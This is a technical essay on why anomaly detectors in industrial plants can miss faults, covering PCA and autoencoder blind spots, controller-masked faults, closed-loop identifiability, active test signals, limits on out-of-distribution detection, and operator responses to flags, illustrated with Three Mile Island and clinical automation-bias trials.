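Lowering a detector's threshold helps only if the fault changes the anomaly score. Some faults change no readings, and others change them in ways the model treats as normal. The learned model can also be badly wrong about the plant while all its residuals look normal, if routine operation never uses the part of the model that is wrong.

### Failures that reach no sensor

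A relief valve in a cooling loop should open if the pressure gets too high. If corrosion jams the valve shut, the temperatures, pressures and flows don't change while the pressure is normal, because a working valve would also be closed. No analysis of those readings can then detect the jam. A burnt-out motor in a standby pump also can't be detected from them until somebody tries to start the pump.

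An extra sensor helps only if it measures something that the fault changes. During normal operation, a position sensor on the relief valve would read "closed" whether the valve worked or was jammed shut. The best remedy is to test the equipment itself, for example by taking the valve to a workshop and raising the pressure until it opens. If a crew does this once a year and the valve can jam at any time, a jam will go unnoticed for about six months on average. The detector doesn't shorten that time, so installing one is no reason to test the valve less often.

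Anomaly detection can sometimes catch a fault that has no sensor of its own. The fans at Cooper had no vibration sensors, but the failing fan affected a temperature that the plant already recorded. Engineers can look for blind spots by working out which readings each known fault would change, but they can't do this for faults that nobody has thought of.

### Changes that the model accepts

A fault can also move the readings in a direction they often move when the plant is healthy. In the two-sensor PCA example, suppose a partial loss of cooling moves the readings from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5). T² is 2.3, well below its threshold of 6.6, and Q is zero. Neither statistic raises a flag, because the plant has been just as warm on many healthy days.

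A fault that shifts the scaled readings by a vector v changes the residuals by

v − PPᵀv

which is zero whenever v is a combination of the retained components. The more components the engineer keeps, the more such directions there are. The monitor for the simulated acetone plant keeps 23 components for 42 variables, so a fault can move the readings in 23 independent directions without affecting Q. Only T² can respond to such a fault, and only once the plant is far from its usual state.

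Adding a variable that accounts for the normal movement often solves the problem. If the two temperatures usually rise because the load has risen, a model that includes the load will predict that they stay near (0, 0) when the load is ordinary. The loss of cooling then produces a residual, if the load measurement is correct.

Data falsified to look normal can also pass a detector, as Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*. The plant therefore has to protect its data as well as analyse them.

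### Autoencoders that reproduce unseen faults

Engineers who use an autoencoder assume that a network trained on healthy data will reconstruct faulty data badly. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this assumption can fail. They start with PCA, which left no residual for the reading (4, 4) in the two-sensor example. PCA leaves no residual for any reading on the plane of the retained components, however far the reading lies from the training data, so it would also reproduce (40, 40) perfectly. An autoencoder that uses only weighted sums learns the same plane when fully trained, so it has the same weakness.

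Most autoencoders also contain nonlinear units, often ReLUs, which set negative values to zero. Far enough outside the training data, moving further away can stop switching any of these units on or off. The network then behaves like a linear one and may extend a line it learned far beyond the training data. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU networks on artificial two-dimensional data and found regions well outside the data where the reconstruction error was lower than for many normal points.

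Sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, largely prevented this. But when the normal data formed two separate clusters, the sigmoid network also reconstructed points in a band between them quite well. A plant with two operating modes could have the same problem if a fault left its readings between those for full power and part load. A limit alarm would miss such readings because they fall between two normal modes, although it would easily catch (40, 40).

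The researchers found similar gaps in a larger network trained on images of handwritten digits. After training it on the digits 4, 5 and 7, they constructed an image that resembled none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal image was 8.47. For a network trained on the digits 0 and 1, the two errors were 0.022 and 1.61.

Bouman and Heskes deliberately searched for these images, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real plant fault would fall into such a gap. The gaps depended on the choice of digits and the network's random starting values, and some disappeared and returned during training. An engineer therefore has to check a network again after retraining.

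They recommend searching for gaps before relying on an autoencoder. The engineer generates readings from many points in the network's middle layer and looks for any with a low error that are unlike all the healthy data. In a large network, an optimisation program can do this search. Plant engineers could then judge whether a real fault might produce those readings. Measuring distance in the middle layer, as T² does for PCA, would catch (40, 40), but it can miss an anomaly whose compressed values are close to those of healthy data.

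### Faults that a controller hides

Suppose water leaves a tank at 10 kg/s, and a controller adjusts the inflow to hold the level at 2 metres. A leak then begins to drain another 0.5 kg/s. The controller raises the inflow to 10.5 kg/s and the level returns to 2 metres, so a detector that monitors only the level raises no flag. If the inflow valve can deliver at most 12 kg/s, the controller can hold the level at 2 metres until the leak exceeds 2 kg/s. The level then begins to fall, and the controller cannot stop it because the inflow is already at its maximum.

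Engineers can find the missing evidence in the controller's actions. In the acetone plant, warmer cooling water hardly changed the column's pressure but clearly changed a valve's position. For the tank, engineers can compare the measured inflow and outflow. If each meter can be wrong by up to 0.2 kg/s, their readings may differ by up to 0.4 kg/s in either direction in a healthy plant, so engineers might set the threshold at 0.4 kg/s. The leak of 0.5 kg/s could then appear as a difference of 0.1 to 0.9 kg/s and might raise no flag. Only a leak of more than 0.8 kg/s is certain to exceed the threshold.

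*Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues, 2025) studies a slower fault of this kind. Deposits build up in a heat exchanger and reduce its heat-transfer coefficient, U. The controller compensates by making the incoming hot stream hotter, which keeps the cold stream's outlet temperature near its target. The researchers prove, for a simple controller that responds in proportion to the error, that U can still be determined from routine measurements if engineers know the exchanger's dimensions, the flows and the properties of the fluids.

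When temperatures are steady, a heat balance on the cold side shows why this works:

U = k × (cold outlet − cold inlet) / (hot outlet − cold outlet)

With the constants from their simulation, k is about 2,135 W/m²K. If the cold stream warms from 381 to 391 K and U is 10,000 W/m²K, the hot outlet is 2.14 K warmer than the cold outlet. If U falls by 15% and the controller keeps the cold outlet at exactly 391 K, this difference grows to 2.51 K.

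A 15% loss therefore produces a temperature change of less than 0.4 K. A hot-outlet thermometer that read 0.4 K too high would make a clean exchanger appear to have nearly the same loss. Anantharaman and colleagues recovered U well in simulation, but they assumed correct values for everything else in the balance. At a plant, the estimate can be only as accurate as those values and the thermometer readings.

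### A wrong model with healthy residuals

Controllers can hide errors in the learned model as well as faults in the plant. As an invented example, let y be the difference between a vessel's temperature and its target in degrees Celsius. The heater's power is u, measured in units of 10 kW above or below its usual setting, and y′ is the temperature difference one minute later. The true plant follows

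y′ = 0.9y + 0.5u

and the controller always sets u = −0.4y. In routine operation, the temperature difference therefore shrinks to

y′ = 0.9y + 0.5(−0.4y) = 0.7y

The learned model is

y′ = 0.5y − 0.5u

In this model, more heating makes the vessel cooler, which is clearly wrong. But with the same controller it predicts

y′ = 0.5y − 0.5(−0.4y) = 0.7y

The two predictions are identical at every temperature. If random disturbances also affect the vessel, the learned model's residuals equal those disturbances, as a perfect model's would. The learned model would therefore pass every residual test described so far and a test on fresh data from routine operation.

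The error becomes dangerous when an operator replaces the controller's action with the system's advice. Suppose the vessel is 1°C too warm. The learned model predicts that u = 1 will bring it back to its target, since 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. The system therefore recommends another 10 kW of heating. In the real plant, this leaves the vessel 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4°C too warm. The correct action was to reduce the power by 18 kW.

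Two other models fit the routine data just as well:

| Model | Prediction for y = 1 with the controller (u = −0.4) | Prediction for y = 1 with u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True plant: 0.9y + 0.5u | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Learned model: 0.5y − 0.5u | 0.7 | 0 |
| Heater has no effect: 0.7y | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Heater has three times its true effect: 1.3y + 1.5u | 0.7 | 2.8 |

Once the operator follows the advice, the thermometer shows 1.4°C where the model predicted 0, a residual of 1.4°C. If ordinary disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.5°C and the threshold is three standard deviations, or 1.5°C, this residual still raises no flag. The system then recommends another increase, to u = 1.4, and the residual grows to 1.96°C. This raises a flag, but only after the operator has made the problem worse twice.

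A novelty check could compare each recommended action with past combinations of y and u, and warn the operator before anyone acts. In the routine data, u is always −0.4y, so the combination y = 1 and u = 1 has never occurred and would trigger a warning. The check would also warn about the correct action, u = −1.8, because that action has never been taken at y = 1 either.

### Identifying a plant under feedback

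Control engineers have studied this problem for half a century. They call a model identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters uniquely. In *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (1976), Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström give the general form of the heater example. For a controller u = gy, adding any number γ to the true effect of the input and subtracting γg from the true effect of y leaves the predictions unchanged. In the heater example, g is −0.4, so the family of equally good models is

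y′ = (0.9 + 0.4γ)y + (0.5 + γ)u

The learned model is the case γ = −1. Collecting more routine data doesn't help, and neither does knowing the controller's setting.

Switching between two controller settings does help. With u = −0.8y, the true plant follows y′ = 0.5y, while the learned model predicts y′ = 0.9y. Knowing one parameter independently is also enough. If engineers know from a cooling test that 90% of the temperature difference remains after a minute without correction, the heater's effect must be 0.5 to fit the routine data.

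A more complicated controller can make the model identifiable without any test. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) derives the exact conditions for a plant with one input, one output and a fixed linear controller. For example, suppose the controller also used the previous reading and set u = −0.4y − 0.1y₋₁. The true plant would then follow 0.7y − 0.05y₋₁, but the learned model would predict 0.7y + 0.05y₋₁. With enough data, engineers could see that the model was wrong.

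This solution depends on knowing how complex the plant is. If the learned model is also allowed to use the previous reading directly, it can subtract 0.1y₋₁ and match the true plant again, with the heater's effect still backwards. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that, in general, engineers can't tell afterwards from the same data whether the plant was identifiable. A flexible neural network makes this harder because it can combine many past readings in many ways.

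Random disturbances cause a further difficulty because the controller reacts to them. According to *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), a model fitted directly to data recorded under these conditions may fail to recover the true plant, even with infinite data. Gustavsson and colleagues list several kinds of feedback for which direct fitting works. The two results are compatible because the favourable cases require a model that also describes the disturbances correctly.

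In the heat-exchanger study, Anantharaman and colleagues trained two networks on data from the controlled exchanger. One had the heat balance built in and learned only the changing coefficient, U. The other learned to predict the temperatures and was penalised during training for violating the heat balance. Both predicted the temperatures well while the controller was running, but without it the second network's predictions were poor by comparison. Feedback may not be the only cause, since a network can do badly on any unfamiliar data, but an advisory system faces the same change in conditions when an operator takes over from the controller.

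### Small deliberate test signals

Passive fault diagnosis uses only the measurements from routine operation. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) notes that this may not detect every fault and contrasts it with active fault diagnosis, which adds a test signal to the plant's input. In the heater example, software could add a small amount d to the controller's output, so that u = −0.4y + d. The true plant would then follow 0.7y + 0.5d, and the learned model would predict 0.7y − 0.5d, so the residual would average d instead of zero.

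Let d alternate between +0.2 and −0.2, which is 2 kW more or less heating each minute. With disturbances of 0.5°C, each reading adds an average of

d²/(2σ²) = 0.2² / (2 × 0.5²) = 0.08

to the score of a sequential probability ratio test between the two models. If both error probabilities are 1%, the score has to reach about 4.6, which takes roughly 57 minutes. Doubling the test signal to 4 kW cuts this to about 14 minutes. Without a test signal, the score would never move.

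In this example, the 2 kW test signal moves the temperature by only about 0.06°C either way, much less than the 0.7°C standard deviation that ordinary disturbances already cause. In a plant with larger disturbances or a weaker response, engineers would need a stronger signal or a longer test.

Noom, Soloviev and colleagues (2024), in *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization*, choose the test signal automatically. They start from the observation that a controlled plant can produce normal data even when it is faulty. Their method has four steps:

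1. List the candidate models, such as the healthy plant and several faulty versions, and give each a probability.
2. For each permitted sequence of inputs, calculate how much the candidates' predicted outputs would overlap. The overlap gives an upper bound on the probability of choosing the wrong candidate.
3. Find the sequence with the lowest bound and apply only its first input.
4. Measure the result, update the probabilities and repeat.

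Computing time is a serious obstacle. Noom and colleagues cite an earlier study that needed 7.5 hours to plan the inputs for three small models, with only three permitted input values. Their own approximations are much faster, but they tested these only in simulation. The method also requires a list of candidate faults, so a test designed to separate a worn pump from a blocked pipe may reveal nothing about a fault that isn't on the list.

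Test signals have drawbacks even when the plant is working normally. Dahm and colleagues note that deliberate changes to a reactor's process data make its control less efficient. In a chemical plant, extra variation may spoil some of the product, and frequent small movements wear out valves.

Safety is harder to assess because engineers have to choose the size of the test before they know which model is right. In the table above, the model with the strong heater responds three times as much as the true plant. If engineers can't rule that model out, they have to make the test small enough to be safe even if it is right. A test could also worsen an existing fault, for example by briefly reducing the flow in a loop that has already lost some of its cooling. The plant should therefore be well within its limits during a test, with the protection system active, and the operators should know about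 the test and be able to stop it.

Operators' routine changes to targets, loads and pumps can supply some of the same information without extra tests. A record of each change lets engineers separate it from the controller's reactions. *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (2016) shows that adding outside signals at suitable points can make a network of connected processes identifiable. A plant with several inputs may need several signals, though not always one for each input. The most useful tests for an advisory system vary the inputs it gives advice about.

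### What no detector can guarantee

Active tests and better models would still not produce a detector for every possible unknown. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that any detector that reduces each reading to a single score will detect some unknowns no better than chance, even if it is built from the exact distribution of healthy data. The proof requires only that different readings can share a score, which is true of nearly any useful score for a plant with several sensors.

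Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two independent quantities that each follow a normal distribution. In a plant, these could be the readings of two unrelated sensors, with distance from the mean as the anomaly score. A hypothetical fault makes the two sensors agree exactly but keeps each pair of readings at the same distance from the mean. For example, if the mean is (0, 0), (3, 1) becomes (2.24, 2.24). The fault doesn't change the scores, so at any threshold the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate.

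A second score, such as the difference between the sensors, would catch this fault but miss others. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the proof to show that several unknowns can also share a distribution of scores. An operator then can't use the score to tell them apart.

The proof by Zhang and colleagues concerns decisions about one sample at a time. Twenty consecutive readings with identical values on two unrelated sensors would be suspicious, so combining readings over time removes this blind spot. But if the detector scores a whole hour of data as one sample, the proof applies again to patterns that last an hour.

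Zhang and colleagues also identify an exception. If healthy and faulty readings never overlap and the detector has a perfect model of the healthy distribution, it can flag every reading that has zero probability in a healthy plant. An almost perfect model can still fail. Suppose a healthy plant has a million equally likely states and a faulty one has 10,000 others. A model that wrongly gives the faulty states 1% of the total probability makes each of them slightly more probable than any healthy state. The model would still describe healthy data very well, so tests on healthy data might not reveal the error.

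Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether a program could learn to detect unknowns from healthy data alone. They call the task learnable if a single method's error approaches the lowest achievable as the training data grow, for every kind of healthy and unknown data in a given set. If that set includes every possible kind, the task isn't learnable for any useful family of detectors. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same reading can come from a healthy plant or a faulty one.

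Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, ordinary fully connected neural networks can learn the task only if the number of possible readings is finite. Digital sensors meet this condition, but that offers little practical help because a plant with 52 sensors that can each show 4,096 values has about 10¹⁸⁸ possible combinations of readings, far more than any training data could cover.

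Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that even if healthy and unknown readings don't overlap and the detector can have any form, the task isn't guaranteed to be learnable. An unknown fault could always lie between the examples in a finite healthy set. The task becomes learnable if a fixed minimum gap separates healthy readings from unknown ones. The detector can then accept every reading within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an unknown reading, and its false alarms decrease as healthy data accumulate.

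The amount of data needed can still be enormous. If each quantity has ten distinguishable levels, three independent quantities have 1,000 combinations and ten quantities have 10 billion. Plant sensor readings tend to change together, which reduces the number considerably, but each new operating mode adds more combinations.

Retraining has the same overlap problem. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that harmless drift and contamination by anomalies can produce identical unlabelled data, so a detector that adjusts its threshold using only those data can't treat the two differently.

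### How many unknowns physics rules out

An engineer could object, with some justification, that these proofs rely on unknowns that no real plant would produce. It is hard to think of a physical fault that makes two unrelated sensors agree while keeping every reading at its original distance from the mean. Fang and colleagues themselves conclude that researchers should design detectors for particular situations instead of looking for one that works everywhere.

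Physical knowledge also helps with the hidden model error. Engineers know that a heater can't cool a vessel, so they can reject the learned model 0.5y − 0.5u without a test. The model 0.8y + 0.25u is harder to reject because it has the correct sign and fits the routine data perfectly, but it gives the heater half its true effect. If the vessel is 1°C too warm, the correction calculated from this model is to reduce the power by 32 kW, which leaves the vessel 0.7°C too cold. Physical knowledge rules out the dangerous error but can leave this smaller one, which only a measurement of the heater's effect would remove.

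The reply is weaker for plant faults, because a broken plant obeys the laws of physics too. Mass and energy balances exclude many combinations of readings that a faulty sensor could produce, but they don't exclude a jammed relief valve or a fouled heat exchanger. All four explanations for the four-degree difference in the cooling loop were physically possible.

Physics doesn't guarantee the minimum gap that Garov and Chaudhuri require either. A leak or a deposit usually starts small, so at first its readings are arbitrarily close to healthy ones. Engineers can accept this if the fault is harmless until it has moved some reading by a detectable amount. For the leaking tank, the difference between inflow and outflow provides such a gap if a leak of up to 0.8 kg/s is harmless, but the level doesn't until the inflow valve is fully open. A leak that small may still be harmful if the liquid is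 toxic, and the plant then needs a sensor for the liquid itself.

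## What happens after a flag

A flag makes a plant safer only if it improves what people do next. Suppose an advisory system recommends higher production just as the detector flags the cooling loop's outlet temperature, which reads 84°C instead of the predicted 80°C. Either the model behind the recommendation or the thermometer may be wrong. Designers have to decide in advance what the operator should see and do in such cases.

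| Response | Cost if the flag was false | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Show the advice with a warning | Small each time, but people may learn to ignore the warnings | Time to check the advice against other evidence |
| Withhold the advice | The operator loses advice that was right | An operator who can diagnose the plant unaided |
| Hand the decision to operators or outside experts | Their time, and a delay in acting | Time to work out what is happening, and instruments that don't depend on the model |
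| Follow written procedures | Slower or less efficient operation | A procedure that fits the symptoms |
| Use a simpler model | Less accurate advice | Reliable inputs, and a model that doesn't share the error |
| Move the plant to a safe state | Lost production, and the risks of the shutdown itself | A state that is safe despite the fault, and working equipment to reach it |

Most flags may be false, so the cost of each response matters. If one flag in 100 is real and an unnecessary shutdown costs $1 million, shutting down at every flag wastes $99 million for each real event. A half-hour check of every flag, at $100 each, would waste about $10,000. So it makes sense to start with a cheap check and shut down only if the evidence grows stronger or the time for checks runs out. If the loop will reach its temperature limit in 20 minutes and a shutdown takes five, the operators have 15 minutes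 for checks, and they need to know this when the flag appears.

A simpler model can take over in some cases. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing design called Simplex, which combines an unverified advanced controller, a trusted fallback controller and a rule for switching between them. An advisory system could similarly switch from a learned model to a heat balance when the cooling loop carries a new load. Switching would not help if the flow meter were stuck, because the heat balance uses the same meter.

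Shutting down the plant is not always safe. The fuel in a nuclear reactor continues to produce heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% of the full-power amount. If a fault in the cooling system caused the flag, the operators still have to deal with that fault after the shutdown.

### Wrong advice and withheld advice

Few experiments have tested these choices in nuclear control rooms. NRC (2022) acknowledges that much of its human factors guidance is based on research in fields such as aviation and defence, and only a limited amount on experiments in a nuclear environment. A recent test of withheld advice comes from medicine, where professionals also have to distinguish between several possible problems using incomplete evidence.

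For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination. The clinicians handled the first three cases alone and the other six with predictions from an AI program. Three of those six included at least one prediction the researchers had classed as potentially harmful.

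The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. For the other 134, the program hid the potentially harmful predictions and showed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only decisions where the researchers had classed the prediction as potentially harmful.

| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
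| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions returned unneeded treatments to about their original level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or given more weight to the conditions whose predictions they saw. In a plant, the corresponding mistake would be to leave a real fault alone because the screen didn't show the usual diagnosis.

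Clear wording may not prevent this, since the clinicians had to confirm before using the program that a withheld prediction could go either way and that they should make their own assessment. Practice might help more. Among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with withheld predictions than without the program. Among those who had used one, the difference was 2 points. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the smaller difference.

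All clinicians did the unaided cases first, so practice or tiredness could have affected comparisons with that baseline. The comparison between shown and withheld predictions doesn't have this problem because assignment was random.

The experiment probably makes withholding predictions look better than it would be with a real detector, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. Only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. Suppose accuracy would be 75% with a correct prediction, 55% with none, and 50% with a wrong one. Hiding a correct prediction would then lower accuracy by 20 percentage points, while hiding a wrong one would raise it by 5. A detector would therefore improve overall accuracy only if more than 80% of the predictions it hid were wrong.

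Showing the advice with a warning avoids this loss but relies on the operator's judgment. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) reports that operators may switch off advanced control when they don't fully understand or trust it. It also cites a study in which people trusted a model less because they noticed mismatches between its predictions and the actual condition of batteries. That reaction is sensible when the model is wrong, but frequent false flags could also make operators distrust a sound model.

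An advisory system could also keep displaying and organising the readings but withhold its recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) has a suitable design for testing this. Its 35 participants worked through 12 simulated medical emergencies: three without AI support, three with an AI summary, and six with a summary and recommendations. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The participants knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how often. A similar trial in a plant simulator could separately measure the value of the summary and the harm from wrong recommendations.

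### Handing over in an unfamiliar situation

A program that hands over to people whenever it detects something new gives them the cases they are least prepared for. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) adds that automation can leave operators watching a plant for long periods without controlling it. If the automation then fails, they have to work out what is happening and act at the same time.

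In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) used 212 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants to study operators' situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what the plant is doing and will do next. They found that training quality and stress were the main factors behind its loss. Both factors are likely to make a handover after a novelty flag difficult, because the operators may never have practised for the situation and an unexplained fault is stressful.

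Experts can help if there is time to reach them. In interviews for *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), a particle accelerator operator estimated that operators diagnose and solve 75 to 80% of issues almost immediately. They solve some of the rest after more work and occasionally pass one to a specialist. Four to eight specialists are typically available. These figures cover all issues at the accelerator, and the ones a novelty detector flags would probably be harder on average. A plant that relies on specialists must also be able to wait for them at night.

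The handover message should therefore give the operator more detail than "unknown condition". For the cooling loop, it could state that the outlet is 4°C above the prediction, that a second thermometer shows the same temperature, that nobody has checked the flow independently, and that the temperature will reach its limit in 20 minutes. The next step would be to measure the flow.

Manual checks can also be wrong. Gursel, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Using artificial intelligence to detect human errors in nuclear power plants*, built a detector for mismatches between vibration data that staff collect by hand and data from permanent sensors. If a crew's reading contradicts the flag, repeating the measurement is safer than dismissing the flag immediately.

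### How many alarms an operator can handle

The industry guide EEMUA 191 and the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 give similar limits for the number of alarms at each operator's position. An average of one alarm every ten minutes, or about 150 a day, is very likely to be acceptable, and two every ten minutes is roughly the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an alarm flood, and the standards recommend that floods take up less than 1% of the time.

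Three false flags a day from one detector would use only 2% of a daily allowance of 150 alarms, but the limits don't account for the time spent investigating each alarm. If each flag takes an hour to investigate, staff would spend three hours a day on false flags. Plants could put flags that don't need an immediate response on a separate watch list, as the power plants in Alberta do.

The limits are hardest to meet when operators most need help. Gursel and colleagues note that when a nuclear plant departs from normal conditions, many alarms may sound at once, which can overload the operator. In the 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds on average. The control system also showed a closed valve as open. Another flag would have helped little unless it had directed the operators to that valve.

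Amazu and colleagues tested several kinds of support on a simulated formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed 87 of them in four groups of 21 to 23. The first group had the basic alarm system, and the second had a system that prioritised the important alarms. The third had the prioritised alarms and procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth had all of this plus AI support, which detected the fault early, explained its possible consequences and gave a shortened procedure for the current situation.

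In the hardest of three scenarios, a cooling failure caused an alarm flood. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, after which a field operator was assumed to have fixed the problem. Prioritising the alarms reduced failures (p = 0.034) and helped participants keep control for longer (p = 0.002). The researchers ran 31 tests in this comparison, so one or two could fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The result for failures is therefore less convincing than the result for time.

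AI support made participants faster and improved their overall performance in the two easier scenarios. In the alarm flood, the only significant change was that they acknowledged more alarms. With two groups of 21 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. It also used faults with known procedures and never gave participants wrong advice, so an unforeseen fault would probably be harder.

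### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened on the pressurizer, the tank that controls this pressure. The reactor shut down automatically within about eight seconds. The valve should have closed a few seconds later but stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

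The operators believed that the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Steam forming elsewhere in the circuit then pushed water into the pressurizer, and its water level rose. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely. They concluded that the circuit contained too much water and cut back the emergency water supply, which had started automatically.

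Other readings did not fit this explanation. The pressure was falling, and the pipe that drained the relief valve was at about 285°F, above the 200°F that one plant procedure gave as a sign that the valve was open. The operators attributed the heat to a valve that they knew had been leaking before the accident, and they expected the pipe to stay hot for a while after the relief valve had opened. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

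Adding water to a pressurizer normally compresses the steam above it and raises the pressure. A rising level with falling pressure breaks this relation, so a detector that compared the two could have raised a flag within minutes. A message that named the relation would have been direct evidence against the belief that the circuit contained too much water.

A less specific flag would have added little. Almost every reading is unusual just after a reactor shuts down, so a detector trained on steady operation would have raised flags even if the valve had closed. A model trained on recent data from the plant could have learned to treat a hot drain pipe from the leaking valve as normal. If the model had also used the indicator light as an input, it would have received the same false signal the operators saw.

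The operators already had anomalous readings and had explained them away. They needed a reason to doubt their explanation and a quick way to test it. A block valve could shut off the line to the relief valve. Staff closed it at about 6:20 a.m., by some accounts because a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it. This stopped the leak, but by then water no longer covered the top of the core.

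In response to the accident, US plants rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms, such as coolant that is too close to boiling. Operators can fall back on these procedures to protect the core before they know what has failed. For an unforeseen fault, such a procedure is much more useful than one that requires operators to identify the accident first, though they still need reliable readings of the symptoms.

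### Keeping competing explanations open

Wang and colleagues, a group at Harbin Institute of Technology, propose rules that could make it harder to settle on one explanation too early. Their framework is for industrial agents, AI programs that change engineering designs and run simulations on them, and they didn't develop it for control rooms. Its procedure for handling anomalies would nevertheless suit a plant and its digital twin:

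1. Check that the observation and the simulation are comparable. They must refer to the same object, configuration, operating conditions, units and period, and the data must be good enough.
2. If they are not comparable, or too many observations are missing, record "insufficient observation". Record an anomaly only if a relevant difference persists between comparable data. A worsening trend can trigger a new check of the model even before there is a confirmed anomaly.
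3. For each possible cause, keep three separate lists: evidence that supports it, evidence that refutes it, and facts that are still unknown. An unknown fact never counts as support.
4. Look for a check that would distinguish the remaining causes. Choose a repair only if it is compatible with all of them. If they call for conflicting repairs, do more checks, isolate the problem or ask a person first.

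The comparability check would resolve some flags before anyone considered a fault. In the cooling loop, it could show that the production schedule was out of date or that the twin was still configured for plain water.

The lists could have been helpful at Three Mile Island. With the benefit of hindsight, the evidence for the two main explanations might have looked like this:

| Reading | Valve closed, too much water | Valve open, water escaping |
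|---|---|---|
| Indicator light off | Unknown, because the light shows only the signal | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Pressurizer level rising | Supports | Unknown, until someone considers steam elsewhere in the circuit |
| Pressure falling | Refutes | Supports |
| Drain pipe still hot | Refutes, unless an old leak or leftover heat explains it | Supports |

The operators should reduce the water supply under one explanation and maintain it under the other. Closing the block valve would have been a good way to tell which explanation was right. But the table would not have helped if nobody had thought of a valve that was stuck open.

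### What the researchers tested

Wang and colleagues have built only parts of the framework. They say they have not established a complete diagnosis service, so diagnosis with separate lists remains a proposal. Their experiments mainly test whether software blocks unsafe engineering changes and waits when it lacks required evidence. With all its rules in use, the software blocked or suspended all 29 hazardous changes in one set. The researchers say this shows agreement with their own specification and is not an estimate of safety, because the rules and test cases share assumptions.

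The tests with missing evidence better show how often caution delays sound proposals. Each decision needed four pieces of evidence, and the researchers made each piece temporarily unavailable with a probability of 20%. The software put 55.5% of sound proposals on hold, close to the expected 59% chance that at least one piece was missing (1 − 0.8⁴). It approved no hazardous proposals, and it released the sound ones when the evidence returned. When the researchers made it treat missing evidence as a pass, it approved hazardous proposals in 48 of 200 runs.

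Another experiment produced the same mistake by accident. The software had to decide whether a rebuilt metal bracket was acceptable. One hole was 1.8 mm from the edge instead of the required 4 mm, and the bracket's record correctly showed a violation. A later module checked the wrong field for this result, found it empty and approved the bracket. The test's expected answer was also wrong, so the approval counted as correct until the researchers examined the record. After they repaired the module, it rejected the bracket and put cases with a missing result on hold.

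Putting a proposal on hold is much easier in a design office than in a control room. Engineers can delay a bracket until they have the missing evidence, but a reactor that is losing water keeps heating up while operators wait. A plant would need to decide in advance what operators should do in the meantime, such as keeping the emergency water supply running while they close the block valve.

Wang and colleagues also did not evaluate what people would do after a handover. In one simulation, a language model proposed actions in 72 episodes under the full set of rules. It completed 54 and reached the six-turn limit in the other 18, which the software then passed to a person.

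## How much protection can be claimed

Operators of hazardous plants have to justify their safety measures in writing. In the United Kingdom they do this in a safety case, which must show that they have reduced each risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An operator who wants to count a detector in that argument needs more than a good detection rate, because people still have to understand the detector's flags and act on them.

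### Five premises

The detector prevents an accident only if every statement in the table is true. Suppose 1,000 dangerous failures or model errors occur, and each statement has a 90% chance of being true if all the statements above it are true.

| Premise | Events for which the argument still holds |
|---|---|
| The failure or model error changes the measurements | 900 |
| The detector flags the change | 810 |
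| The flag comes in time | 729 |
| The operators judge the cause well enough | 656 |
| Their response is safe | 590 |

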